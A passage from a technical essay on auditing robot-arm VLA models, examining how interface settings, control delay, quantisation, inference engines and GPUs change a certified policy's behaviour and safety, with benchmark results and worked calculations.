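Safety standards usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If the controller caps the arm at 1 metre a second, the scanner and controller react in 0.1 seconds, and the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop, the required distance between the person and the arm is 2.6 × 0.5 = 1.3 metres, plus an allowance for measurement error. (The figures for the arm are invented.) New weights cannot change any of these terms as long as the cap holds, but a heavier gripper can, because the arm takes longer to stop. The company can therefore keep this evidence through twelve monthly updates, but must revisit it when a technician changes the gripper.

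EASA's paper makes a similar division for aviation. For each of four kinds of change to an approved model, it lists which objectives apply again and where the applicant can take credit from earlier work.

| Change | Evidence that can mostly carry over | Evidence to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| New computer for the same model | Data and training | Adaptation to the computer, and tests of the inference model |
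| New version of the training software | Data | Training, adaptation and tests |
| New place of use, such as another airport | Data-quality requirements and some of the training evidence | Data for the new conditions, tests of the trained model, and most of the adaptation and testing |
| New function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Very little | Nearly everything |

Using a model in a new place requires more work than running it on a new computer, because the training and test data have to represent the new place, while a new computer leaves the data unchanged. For robots, this suggests that moving an arm from a warehouse to a kitchen deserves more attention than replacing its graphics card, even though the move may not change any of the arm's files or components.

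If the evidence were divided, the company with 200 sites would assess the policy twelve times a year and each site once, and would run a short check at each site after each update. That is still a lot of work, but a company could do it.

The saving depends on how completely the engineers can specify the interface between policy and robot. The units, control rate, gripper convention and longest acceptable delay are easy to write down, and most of Tai's manifest consists of such items. The images are much harder to specify. A developer can state the range of camera heights and light levels for which a policy is suitable, but cannot list every visual difference that might cause it to make mistakes. EASA uses "novelty" for data that fall within all the stated operating conditions but would have fallen outside them if somebody had thought to include another parameter. Images with a mirror behind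 the bench could be an example. A learned policy can fail because of a quantity that nobody has named, unlike Ariane 5, which failed because of one that engineers knew how to measure and could have put in the requirements.

For this reason, even when the evidence is divided, the assembled system still has to be tested at the end. EASA asks for tests on the target computer, then for tests with the model connected to its real sensors and the neighbouring equipment. On a robot arm, the tests with real sensors would catch a camera mounted at the wrong angle, which no evidence from the model's developer could rule out. How much of the final test can be skipped after an update depends on how much a change in settings, timing or hardware alters what the arm does.

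## How much interface settings and timing change behaviour

In March 2026, Choi and colleagues tried to reproduce the scores that six teams had reported for their published models. They ran the models in vla-eval on three simulated benchmarks, LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv. Some scores first came out far too low, in each case because of a single setting outside the weights.

### What each wrong setting does

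The score of X-VLA, an open VLA model, fell from 97.8 to 42 per cent on LIBERO when the serving code took the robot's readings of its own body from the wrong source. A simulator can report a hand's position in several ways, for example at the wrist or at the fingertips. The model learned which movements go with the readings used in training, so if the readings come from another source, it produces movements that would suit an arm in a slightly different place.

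Confusing absolute with relative actions reduced the success rate to zero. Suppose the hand is 39 cm in front of the robot's base, and the model outputs a target of 40 cm. A controller set up for absolute positions moves the hand 1 cm, but one set up for changes in position tries to move it another 40 cm, and does so again at the next step. A speed cap would slow the arm, but the arm would still move away from the bowl.

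The rotation error is harder to spot. The simulator describes the hand's orientation with four numbers, while OpenVLA-OFT takes three, which combine an axis and an angle. Those three numbers can describe the same orientation in two ways, because a turn of 190 degrees about one axis is the same as a turn of 170 degrees about the opposite axis. OpenVLA-OFT uses angles up to 360 degrees, but the first conversion that Choi and colleagues wrote kept every angle below 180. When the hand turned past 180 degrees, the three numbers changed sign although the hand had barely moved. A gripper that points straight down is often about 180 degrees from its reference orientation, so this could easily happen mid-grasp. Success fell from 97 to 83 per cent on LIBERO-Goal and from 95 to 56 per cent on LIBERO-Long, whose longer tasks give the error more chances to cause a failure.

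Leaving out OpenVLA's central crop lowered its score by only about 3 points. The crop keeps the middle of the picture and enlarges it, so without it objects look slightly smaller and closer to the centre than they did in training.

GR00T, Nvidia's VLA model, needs the pose of the robot's hand as an input, but only an internal version of the SimplerEnv simulator supplies it, not the official one. Without the pose, scores of 30 to 55 per cent fell to zero. The camera image still showed the arm, but that was evidently not enough for a model trained to use the pose as well.

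Choi and colleagues found these errors by comparing intermediate values with those in reference implementations. An auditor who has the weights but no reference code could not make this comparison, and might conclude that the model is poor.

### Scores with the settings restored

With the recovered settings, most results came close to the published scores. On LIBERO, all six models came within about 2 points of the reported figures. On CALVIN, which measures how many tasks in a row a robot completes, X-VLA scored 4.30 and DB-CogACT 4.02, 0.13 and 0.04 below their published results. On SimplerEnv, X-VLA was 1 point below its published score, DB-CogACT was 6 points below, and GR00T, at 59.7 per cent, was 8 points below. DB-CogACT's gap may be partly chance, since even 288 runs would leave a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way. Nobody has explained GR00T's gap, but another missing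 setting could be the cause.

These results support part of the weights view. X-VLA regained 55 points without further training, so its weights already contained the skill, and no choice of settings would get an untrained network to 97.8 per cent. But with different settings, the same weights file produced both a robot that nearly always succeeded and one that failed more often than not. Tai's replays with the wrong metadata key also suggest that settings change behaviour, but in the X-VLA tests the model was in control and could react to its mistakes.

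Each of the five settings has a correct value, so someone who holds that the deployed model is the saved weights can still call a wrong value a fault. This argument works less well for timing, which depends on the computer and on choices that integrators are entitled to make.

### An arm with a 200-millisecond delay

If an arm receives 30 commands a second, each control step lasts 33 milliseconds, so a model call that takes 200 milliseconds causes a delay of six steps. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts all the time between sending the observation and receiving the actions as delay, including time spent on the network and on preparing inputs. Moving the model to a machine in another room can therefore change the delay even if the graphics card is the same.

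In synchronous execution, the arm and the model take turns:

1. The arm stops, and the software captures an image.
2. The arm holds still for six steps while the model computes an action chunk.
3. The arm carries out the first part of the chunk, say ten actions, which takes 333 milliseconds.
4. The arm stops again for the next image.

The arm is still where the image shows it when it starts to move, but a rolling ball is not.

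In asynchronous execution, the software captures the image and calls the model while the arm is still carrying out the old chunk. The arm never stops. If it moves at 0.5 metres a second, then by the time the new chunk arrives it has travelled

0.5 m/s × 0.2 s = 10 cm

from where the image shows it. The first six actions of the new chunk cover the time that has just passed, so the serving code should skip them and begin with the seventh. If it begins with the first, an arm that uses relative actions may make the same 10 cm of movement twice.

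The execution horizon also depends on the delay. An asynchronous arm with a six-step delay can't switch to a new chunk more often than every six actions, unless it runs several calls at once. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) introduced *real-time chunking*, a widely used method that sets the horizon to the larger of the user's minimum and the actual delay. The horizon can then change from one chunk to the next, so a manifest can record the rule but not a fixed value.

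Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, define staleness as the average time between capturing an image and carrying out an action based on it. With an execution horizon of H actions and a delay of L steps, synchronous execution has a staleness of

(H − 1)/2 + L

which is 10.5 steps, or 350 milliseconds, for the arm above. Asynchronous execution has the same staleness if the software starts each call as late as it can without making the arm wait. If it starts each call as soon as the last one finishes, staleness becomes

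(3L − 1)/2

or 8.5 steps (283 milliseconds), at the cost of more computing. Asynchronous execution keeps the arm moving, but the information it acts on may be no fresher.

The execution mode also affects how long the arm takes to react to something unexpected. In the worst case, a person reaches across the bench just after the camera has captured an image. According to *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a synchronous arm must then finish the current call, carry out the chunk and make another call before it responds, which takes 733 milliseconds here. An asynchronous arm that calls the model continuously takes 400. But the mode that reacts more slowly is not always more dangerous, because the synchronous arm stands still during both calls and so moves only about 17 cm before it responds, compared with 20 cm for the asynchronous arm.

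### Measured effects of delay

Some models tolerate a delay well when nothing in the scene moves by itself. Chen (2026), in *Same Path, Less Time*, ran the same π0.5 checkpoint 400 times in each mode on LIBERO. It succeeded in 96.3 per cent of runs without delay. With a delay of three 50-millisecond steps, it succeeded in 95.8 per cent synchronously and 95.0 per cent asynchronously. SmolVLA, a smaller model, did worse with a five-step delay, falling from 75 per cent to 64 per cent synchronously and 60 per cent asynchronously.

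Chen also tested serving code that starts each new chunk at its first action instead of skipping the actions whose time has passed. On two LIBERO suites, π0.5's success rate fell from 93.5 to 71 per cent over 200 runs. The arm was moving at up to one and a half times its normal speed, which probably made the error worse, but the delay was only two steps.

*SmolVLA* (2025) reports that synchronous and asynchronous execution had comparable success rates across three tasks on real arms. In a fixed time, though, the arm moved 19 cubes into a box when run asynchronously and 9 when run synchronously, so asynchronous execution would also move it past a nearby person's hand about twice as often.

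Delay matters more when the target moves. Wen and colleagues changed four LIBERO tasks so that a basket, plate or cabinet moved along a closed path, and chose models that nearly always succeeded when the target stood still. With the target moving at 0.1 metres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut success from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent on one task and from 86.5 to 74 per cent on another, although the target moves only 1 cm in that time. They conclude that old images mainly harm tasks that need precision, such as setting a bowl on a narrow plate, while pauses harm tasks that need continuous motion, such as pulling open a drawer in a moving cabinet.

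They also fitted a formula that predicts success at untested delays, with a typical error of about 6 to 8 points. That is accurate enough to help an integrator choose a computer, but not to let an auditor rule out a loss of 2 points.

Jung and colleagues ran the largest experiment, with 43,200 simulated runs of four models on three computers. They varied how much of a chunk was still to be carried out when the software made the next call. When this share rose from 10 to 50 per cent, success fell for every model on every computer. On a desktop graphics card, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT lost 15 to 20 points, and GR00T N1.6 and Cosmos-Policy lost 31 to 49. However, the experiment also shortened the time between commands as the share grew, which made the arm work up to 3.9 times faster. Some of the loss may therefore come from speed rather than old images.

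Developers can also train a model to tolerate delay. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to expect the arm to have moved since the image was taken. The model succeeded in 94.6 per cent of LIBERO runs with a three-step delay, compared with 96.8 per cent for an ordinary version without delay. In Kinetix, a set of fast simulated games such as catching and balancing, their method raised success at a four-step delay from 51.2 to 81.7 per cent. This partly supports treating the saved weights as the deployed model, because the weights contain the tolerance. But the tolerance covers a range of delays, and someone still has to check that the installed computer stays within that range. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared four remedies at delays of up to 20 steps and found that real-time chunking did well at short delays but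 degraded sharply when long delays were combined with long chunks.

### A hand in the way

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *React When You Need To*, provide the clearest evidence that timing can matter to safety. They used π0.5 to control a real arm that had to pick up a cube and carry it to a plate while an operator held a hand in the workspace. In some trials the hand stayed still, and in others the operator kept moving it into the arm's new path. They varied when the software called the model, but kept the model, the task and the chunk length (50 actions, at 30 a second) the same.

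| When the software calls the model | Picks up the cube, hand still | Avoids a still hand | Avoids a moving hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the whole chunk, with the arm stopped | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 45 actions after the last call ended | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 25 actions after the last call ended | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 actions after the last call ended | 30% | 100% | 90% |
| As soon as the last call ended | 0% | 100% | 95% |

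Each figure comes from 20 trials. The synchronous arm carried out 50 actions, which took about 1.7 seconds, before it used a new image, and it hit the hand every time. The arms that made frequent calls nearly always steered round the hand, but they kept nudging the cube away as they tried to grasp it. Wu and colleagues added a small network that triggers an early call when the scene changes, and the arm with this network succeeded in all 20 trials in each condition.

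The grasping failures may be specific to the experimental set-up. With real-time chunking, the arm never picked up the cube when the hand was still, although Chen found that the method completed 91.7 per cent of simulated LIBERO tasks. The failure to avoid a moving hand is more likely to occur in other set-ups, because no arm can respond to an image it hasn't used yet.

Differences in the execution horizon decided whether the robot hit someone's hand, even though nobody had set anything incorrectly. This counts against the weights view. An auditor should therefore name the execution horizon and the calling schedule in the certificate, at least where people can reach into the workspace.

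### Contact force and knocked objects

Wu and colleagues counted contacts with the hand but did not measure their force. Choi, Wen, Jung, Chen, Tang and their colleagues measured task success, and some also measured speed or energy. Liu and Thapa Magar came closer to measuring harm in *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026). They ran π0.5 in 4,000 simulated runs, combining five delays with four camera positions. They recorded a violation whenever the robot pushed a non-task object more than 2 cm, or pressed on a non-task object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons.

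| Camera | Delay | Success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | None | 97% | 4.5% |
| As in training | 400 ms | 92% | 8.0% |
| Turned by 60 degrees | None | 57% | 21.5% |
| Turned by 60 degrees | 400 ms | 6% | 58.5% |

With the usual camera position, the delay added 3.5 points to the violation rate. With the camera turned, it added 37. The difference,

(58.5 − 21.5) − (8.0 − 4.5) = 33.5 points

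is risk that would not show up if an auditor tested the camera and the delay separately and added the results. In one pair of tests, the arm put the bowl on the plate safely with either problem alone. With both, it swept across the table, knocked another bowl 19 cm and pressed on the table with 201 newtons.

Liu and Thapa Magar explain this partly by safety margins. As an invented example, suppose the arm normally clears a jug by 3 cm, and the camera error and the delay each reduce that clearance by 2 cm. Neither alone makes the arm touch the jug, but together they do.

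A delay of 400 milliseconds is long but plausible. π0.5 took 221 milliseconds per chunk on the consumer graphics card that Liu and Thapa Magar used, and *vla.cpp* (2026) describes a real two-armed robot whose on-board computer needed about 470 milliseconds per chunk to run GR00T N1.6. The extra risk with the camera turned by 60 degrees was already 16.5 points at a delay of 200 milliseconds.

The violation rate is only a rough guide to injury. Liu and Thapa Magar set the force threshold at one and a half times the largest comparable force in normal runs, not at a level known to hurt people, and the simulation included no people. They tested one model on ten tasks. Most violations happened in runs that also failed, and runs that succeeded but broke a limit never exceeded 5 per cent. An auditor who counted only successes would therefore have missed few unsafe successes here, but would not have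 seen that the failures became more dangerous. With the camera turned by 60 degrees, the share of failed runs with a violation rose from 44 to 62 per cent as the delay went from zero to 400 milliseconds.

### What an acceptance test would catch

Suppose an integrator accepts an arm if it succeeds in at least eight of ten trials. For each error, the integrator can calculate the chance that the arm still passes, assuming the trials are independent and the real arm succeeds as often as the simulated one.

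| Error or setting | Success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute and relative actions confused | 0% | 0% |
| Hand pose missing (GR00T) | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong source for body readings (X-VLA) | 42% | 2% |
| Wrong rotation convention, Long tasks | 56% | 11% |
| New chunk begins with its first action | 71% | 41% |
| Central crop left out (OpenVLA) | about 73% | 47% |
| Wrong rotation convention, Goal tasks | 83% | 77% |
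| Delay of 400 ms, camera as in training | 92% | 96% |
| Long gap between calls, hand still | 100% | 100% |

The test reliably catches the errors at the top, but the arm may swing across the bench on the first trial if absolute and relative actions are mixed up.

With the rotation error, an integrator would probably accept the arm after trying only short tasks but would probably reject it after trying long ones. Ten trials are almost useless for detecting the missing crop, because even with the correct crop, OpenVLA would pass only 56 per cent of the time. Comparing the arm's commands with those of a reference implementation on the same recorded images would be a much better way to detect both errors.

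That comparison would not reveal a long delay or a long execution horizon, because the software has no time limit when it processes a recorded image. To find timing errors, an auditor has to test on the computer that will run the arm, with that computer's other programs running, and log when the camera captures each image and when the arm carries out each resulting action. The scene also has to include something that moves.

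## How much precision, software and hardware change behaviour

An integrator whose on-board computer needs nearly half a second per action chunk will probably look for a smaller version of the model, usually made by quantisation, which stores each number in fewer bits. OpenVLA-OFT uses about 15 gigabytes of graphics memory at the usual 16 bits per number, and about 6 when its language model has four-bit weights. After quantisation, the robot runs on different numbers from those the auditor tested, although most people would still call it the same model.

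### Rounding a model's numbers

Four bits can represent only 16 values. A common method uses the whole numbers from −8 to 7 and multiplies them by a scale, chosen so that the largest weight in a group becomes 7. For a group containing the weights 0.70, 0.32, −0.11 and 0.04, the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 and rounded | Weight after quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 |
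| 0.32 | 3 | 0.30 |
| −0.11 | −1 | −0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

These errors are small, but one large weight can make them much worse. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the last three weights in the table would become zero. Eight bits allow whole numbers up to 127, so even with the large weight, 0.32 would become 0.33. To limit the effect of large weights, software often gives each group of 128 weights its own scale.

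Software can also round activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Activations depend on the camera image, so the software has to either set their scales while the robot runs or calibrate them, which means estimating the scales beforehand from sample data. W4A8 means four-bit weights and eight-bit activations. W4 alone means that the activations keep their original precision, normally 16 bits.

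Quantisation can be simulated or real, regardless of whether the robot is simulated. In simulated quantisation, the software rounds the numbers and then does the arithmetic at ordinary precision. This shows how rounding affects the robot's behaviour but saves no time or memory. Real quantisation stores the numbers in fewer bits and processes them with special kernels, which are small programs for the graphics card. Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026), in *LoopQ*, examined four public releases of quantised VLA models and found that three only simulate quantisation.

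The correct precision label for a model can depend on the kernel that runs it. Bukhari and colleagues ran the same four-bit files with two kernels. One converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, while the other also rounds the activations to eight bits. The same file, with the same hash, can therefore run as W4A16 or W4A8.

The running model can also fail abruptly. With AWQ, a quantisation method that rescales the weights before rounding to protect the important ones, one camera frame produced a number too large for the 16-bit format. The server crashed, and the 68 episodes it could not run counted as failures. The other 432 episodes in that LIBERO suite had a success rate of 97.7 per cent, so an auditor who looked only at completed runs would have missed the problem. On a real arm, the danger would depend on what the controller does when commands stop arriving.

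### Four models at lower precision

In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested simulated quantisation on four VLA models, across 409 runs and 94,574 simulated episodes. In the main comparison, they rounded each number to the nearest allowed value, without calibration. The table gives success rates for two of the models as percentages. Each figure is based on 200 episodes.

| Model | Suite | Original | W8 | W4 | W8A8 | W4A8 | W4A4 |
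|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Spatial | 99.0 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | Object | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 94.0 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 96.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | Long | 95.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 96.5 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 100.0 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 36.0 | 21.5 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 97.5 | 98.0 | 93.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 96.0 | 97.5 | 82.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
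| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 92.5 | 93.5 | 88.5 | 64.0 | 76.0 | 0 |

With eight-bit weights, no model's success rate fell more than 1.5 points below the original on any suite, across four models and four suites. Eight-bit activations made little difference to π0.5 but nearly disabled OpenVLA-OFT. With four-bit activations, three of the models never succeeded, while π0, an older relative of π0.5, succeeded in 31 to 74 per cent of episodes.

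Most of the damage to OpenVLA-OFT came from quantising its last layer, which produces the numbers that describe the movement. This layer has 28,672 of the 7.4 billion weights that Xu and colleagues quantised, or about 0.0004 per cent. When they applied W4A8 to that layer alone, success on Spatial fell from 100 to 18 per cent. When they left it at full precision and applied W4A8 to the other 441 layers, success was between 94 and 98 per cent on every suite.

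Xu and colleagues suspect that errors in the last layer do so much harm because they pass directly into the robot's movement. They have not tested this explanation, and it does not hold for every model. π0.5 kept 97 per cent success even with its output layer at W4A4.

### Why bit width is not enough

Rounding more of a model can do less damage. When Xu and colleagues applied W4A4 to 126 layers of π0.5's action head, the part that turns the model's internal representation into movements, success on Spatial was 7.0 per cent. It rose to 70.5 per cent when they also rounded the remaining 41 layers. The same change raised success on Object from 0–2 per cent to 60–63 per cent across three repeats.

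Rounding the extra layers also brought the predicted actions closer to the original model's on 217 of 219 recorded inputs. Some of the rounding errors may cancel each other out, although nobody has shown how.

Rounding errors can also do much more damage together than separately. Rounding the head's attention layers lowered the success rate by 1.0 point, and rounding a set of layers that adjust its internal scaling lowered it by 5.5. Rounding both sets lowered it by 97.5 points. An auditor who tested each change only separately could miss that the robot almost always fails with both.

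Two copies with the same bit width can also behave very differently, depending on how the engineer rounds the numbers:

- At W3, π0.5 succeeded in 20 per cent of Spatial episodes with one scale for each row of weights, and in 97 per cent with one scale for every 64 weights.
- At W4A4, the 126-layer version went from 7 to 99 per cent after Xu and colleagues set its ranges using two recorded episodes.
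- The same calibration method made π0 worse at W4A4, lowering its success from 61.0 to 10.5 per cent.

*Quantize by Doing* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with VLAQuantBench, reports an even wider gap. With π0.5 at W4A4, HoloQ-VLA, a published method that transforms the numbers before rounding them, averaged 98 per cent on LIBERO, while plain rounding scored zero.

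Bit width alone cannot reliably separate minor changes from major ones. A rule that counted eight bits or more as minor would have passed OpenVLA-OFT at W8A8, which succeeded on Goal in 13 per cent of episodes. To judge a change, an auditor also needs to know which layers the engineer rounded, how they set the scales, and which data they used for calibration.

### Losses that LIBERO misses

LIBERO can detect a collapse in performance but is much worse at detecting a loss of a few points. Bukhari and colleagues therefore also tested quantised models on LIBERO-plus, which changes the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the arrangement of objects. They ran more than 180,000 episodes across both benchmarks. They tested each quantised copy with the same engine and on the same perturbed tasks as its original.

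The study compared three generic quantization methods for language models (plain rounding, AWQ and GPTQ) with two designed for VLA models (ActQuant and QuantVLA). Apart from the AWQ crash, no generic four-bit method lost more than 1.2 points on LIBERO. The differences between methods were clearer on the perturbed tasks.

| Model and method, about four bits per weight | Change on LIBERO | Change on LIBERO-plus |
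|---|---|---|
| π0.5, AWQ | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| π0.5, ActQuant | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ActQuant | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| UniVLA, AWQ | −0.7 | −4.3 |

LIBERO scores reflected only part of the loss from ActQuant on OpenVLA-OFT, and none of the loss from QuantVLA. On the mildest perturbations, GR00T with QuantVLA scored slightly higher than the original model (88.8 against 87.0 per cent), but on the hardest it scored 12.4 points lower (43.8 against 56.2). Bukhari and colleagues suggest that a small rounding error rarely matters in a familiar scene, where the model strongly favours one action, but can change the outcome when the model rates two actions almost equally.

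The specialised methods may not cause all of the loss themselves. ActQuant and QuantVLA also use eight-bit activations, and Bukhari and colleagues can't say how much of the loss comes from those. At three bits per weight, plain rounding with eight-bit activations lost 4.8 points on π0.5, about the same as ActQuant's 5.3. Generic methods sometimes lose several points too. AWQ lost 4.3 on UniVLA, which generates its output one token at a time.

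Comparing commands on recorded images can reveal severe damage, but not losses of a few points like these. For π0.5, the AWQ version's commands differed from the original's by 3.6 per cent on average and the ActQuant version's by 3.3 per cent, yet only the ActQuant version succeeded less often under perturbation. In VLAQuantBench, the settings that ruined π0.5 produced much larger command errors than the harmless ones.

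### The same file on two engines

The inference engine can change a model's success rate even without quantisation. Bukhari and colleagues ran one 16-bit π0.5 file on their own engine and on the engine released with ActQuant. On LIBERO, it succeeded in 96.5 per cent of episodes on their engine and 97.0 per cent on ActQuant's, which is not a meaningful difference. On LIBERO-plus, the figures were 86.6 and 82.9 per cent.

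About half of the gap may come from how the two engines draw random noise. π0.5 starts each action chunk from random noise and refines it in ten steps. Bukhari and colleagues' engine draws new noise for every call, while ActQuant's reuses the same sample. If a grasp fails and the scene has barely changed, an arm that starts from the same noise may repeat almost the same movement. When Bukhari and colleagues fixed the noise on their own engine, the success rate fell from 86.6 to 84.8 per cent.

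The other 1.9 points came mostly from tasks with reworded instructions or noisy images. Each engine has its own code for preparing text and images, so differences in that code are a plausible cause. The engines also add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding slightly. Small differences in action can then grow as the robot sees different images and responds to them. These explanations are tentative because neither half of the gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

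Tai's manifest has no field for whether an engine reuses its random noise, even though this reuse changes the probability of an action and so falls under his definition of the executable policy.

### Three graphics processors

Changing the graphics processor (GPU) affected success much less. Bukhari and colleagues copied the same model files to an H100 (a data-centre GPU), an L4 (a smaller server GPU) and a Jetson AGX Thor (a computer built for robots). They ran 15 configurations on each machine, using the same 120 LIBERO episodes and 252 LIBERO-plus tasks. The outcomes agreed in 90 to 99 per cent of episodes, although the Thor needed newer versions of several libraries.

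Some of the remaining disagreement may be ordinary variation between repeated runs of the same robot policy. The comparison was also fairly small, so it could confirm only losses of about 5 points or more. It is good evidence that a new GPU does not usually cause a collapse in performance, but it cannot show that two machines are equally safe.

The comparison also leaves out delay. The 16-bit π0.5 took 67 milliseconds per call on the H100, 167 on the L4 and 186 on the Thor.

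Quantisation can increase the delay. Four-bit models ran up to 14 per cent faster on the L4 with suitable kernels, but every one that Bukhari and colleagues timed on the H100 or the Thor was slower than its 16-bit original on the same engine. On the Thor, the ActQuant option that looked fastest on paper, which uses eight-bit integer arithmetic, increased OpenVLA-OFT's time per call from 255 to 492 milliseconds. At 30 commands a second, that raises the delay from about 8 steps to about 15.

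### Low precision on real arms

Xu, Jin and their colleagues also tested quantised models on a Franka Research 3 arm, with 50 trials per setting. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 separately for this arm, so the weights differed from those used in the simulated tests.

| Task | Model | Success at W8A8 | Success at W4A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | OpenVLA-OFT | 86% | 14% |
| Pick | π0.5 | 80% | 22% |
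| Pick and place | OpenVLA-OFT | 70% | 16% |
| Pick and place | π0.5 | 82% | 32% |

Models with eight-bit weights stayed within 6 points of the 16-bit originals' success rates, whether or not their activations were also rounded to eight bits. Three-bit weights reduced success substantially. With four-bit weights, rounding the activations to eight bits lowered success by a further 18 to 40 points.

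The simulated results would have misled an integrator about both models. In simulation, π0.5 worked as well at W4A8 as at full precision, but it mostly failed on the real arm. OpenVLA-OFT did badly at W8A8 in simulation but worked well on the arm. These results show that an auditor cannot approve a bit setting for one version of a model just because it worked for another. The weights and tasks also differed between simulation and the arm, so the move to hardware may not have caused the reversal.

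*Quantize by Doing* reports a more extreme case. At W4A6, π0.5 succeeded in 97.5 per cent of LIBERO-Spatial episodes. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up coloured cubes with a Franka arm. At W4A6, the fine-tuned model failed in all six trials, while the full-precision version succeeded in all six. If the two versions were equally good, a split this extreme would occur by chance about once in 460 experiments.

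W8A8 succeeded in five of the six trials and W4A8 in one. A mixed setting that the researchers had chosen to preserve success in simulation scored 98.5 per cent there but failed all six trials on the arm. In every failure at W4A6 or with the mixed setting, the model never output a command to close the gripper. Leaving a cube on the table is harmless, but a similar fault in an arm already holding something might make it let go.

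Nobody has identified the cause. X-VLA did not show the same problem. It succeeded in 13 of 30 trials after quantisation and 11 before, but 30 trials are too few to rule out a drop of 15 percentage points in its success rate.

### Quantisation drift

Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing in the Loop*, propose a mechanism they call quantisation drift. (Their method is also called LoopQ, but it is unrelated to the benchmark.) They studied models with only two bits per weight, and describe a process with three steps:

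1. The quantisation method chooses roundings that do little harm on frames from human demonstrations.
2. The quantised robot moves slightly differently and reaches a position that the demonstrations did not contain.
3. Rounding errors that had no effect on the demonstration frames now affect the movement, which takes the robot further from familiar positions.

A layer with two inputs shows how an error can stay hidden. Suppose its output is

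y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and x₂ is always close to zero in the demonstrations. Rounding w₂ from 0.5 to 0 then changes almost nothing, so the method has no reason to avoid it. If the robot reaches a position where x₂ is 1, the output is wrong by 0.5.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea by calibrating the models on positions that the quantised robot had reached itself and on images with altered lighting and framing. Under perturbation, success rose only slightly, from 55.9 to 57.5 per cent for GR00T N1.7 and from 72.6 to 73.4 per cent for π0.5. For GR00T, adding only the robot's own positions lowered success to 54.8 per cent. Drift probably occurs, but these results are weak evidence that it is the main reason low-bit robots fail.

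Drift also doesn't fully explain the W4A6 failure. That test used plain rounding without calibration, so fitting to demonstration frames could not have hidden the errors. The second and third steps could still have happened, since any rounding error can take a robot somewhere unfamiliar, but Chen and colleagues did not test that case.

Very low precision can work on a real robot arm. In one test, a two-bit version of π0.5 succeeded in 58 of 75 trials, compared with 59 for the full-precision version. The two-bit model had been further adjusted to bring its internal signals closer to the original's, and some of the calibration data came from running the two-bit policy on that same arm.

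### Where the two benchmarks agree and differ

VLAQuantBench and the LoopQ benchmark both found that eight-bit weights are nearly harmless in simulation, and that real low-bit execution saves memory but is often slower. In VLAQuantBench, all four real quantisation methods made OpenVLA-OFT slower on a desktop graphics card.

VLAQuantBench found that W4A8 nearly disabled OpenVLA-OFT on three of the four suites, while LoopQ found that ActQuant, which also uses eight-bit activations, lowered its LIBERO score by only 1.3 points. The results probably differ because Bukhari and colleagues left the model's action head at 16 bits, including the last layer, which VLAQuantBench identified as the weak point. VLAQuantBench got similarly good results when it protected that layer.

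The findings on calibration are also compatible. Bukhari and colleagues found that calibrated methods did no better than plain rounding when the weights were four-bit. The large gains from calibration in VLAQuantBench came with four-bit activations, which LoopQ did not test.

VLAQuantBench includes a real arm, but with 200 episodes per setting it could easily miss a 4-point loss in success rate. LoopQ could detect a loss that small but used no physical robots, and both benchmarks measured success rather than harm.

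### Is a quantised copy the audited model?

If a model is identified strictly by its weights, even a nearly lossless eight-bit copy counts as a new model, because rounding the weights changes their hash. This rule also misses several changes that matter more, since rounding the activations, choosing another kernel or moving to another engine can leave the file untouched. Relaxing the rule to count every quantised copy as the same model stored less precisely would put versions of OpenVLA-OFT scoring 96 per cent and 2 per cent under one approval.

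The executable policy is a better fit because it includes everything that affects the command. But the manifest has to be more detailed than Tai's, and adding "W4A8" would not be enough. It should record the precision of each layer, the rounding method, the calibration data, the kernel, the engine version and the treatment of random noise. Under this definition, a new GPU would also count as a new policy, even though success barely changed across the three GPUs that Bukhari and colleagues tested.

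If an auditor judges by behaviour and accepts a loss of 2 points, GR00T quantised with QuantVLA would pass on LIBERO and fail on LIBERO-plus. An auditor who used only LIBERO, the standard benchmark, would have approved a copy that does much worse when the camera moves.

An assessor who certifies the whole system doesn't have to decide whether the quantised copy is the same model as the original. The assessor tests the quantised version on the computer and arm that will use it, as EASA asks for aircraft in its concept paper. In the W4A6 case, six attempts to pick up a cube would have been enough to find the fault.

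## Whether an auditor can establish what is running

Defining the deployed model as the executable policy or the whole system gives the auditor a long list of settings to check. The list is useful only if someone can confirm that the robot matches it. A robot can differ from its description even when nobody is dishonest. Several recent releases of quantised robot models don't match their descriptions, even though the engineers who publish such models have good reason to describe them accurately, since others will download the files and try to repeat the results.

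### Releases that differ from their descriptions

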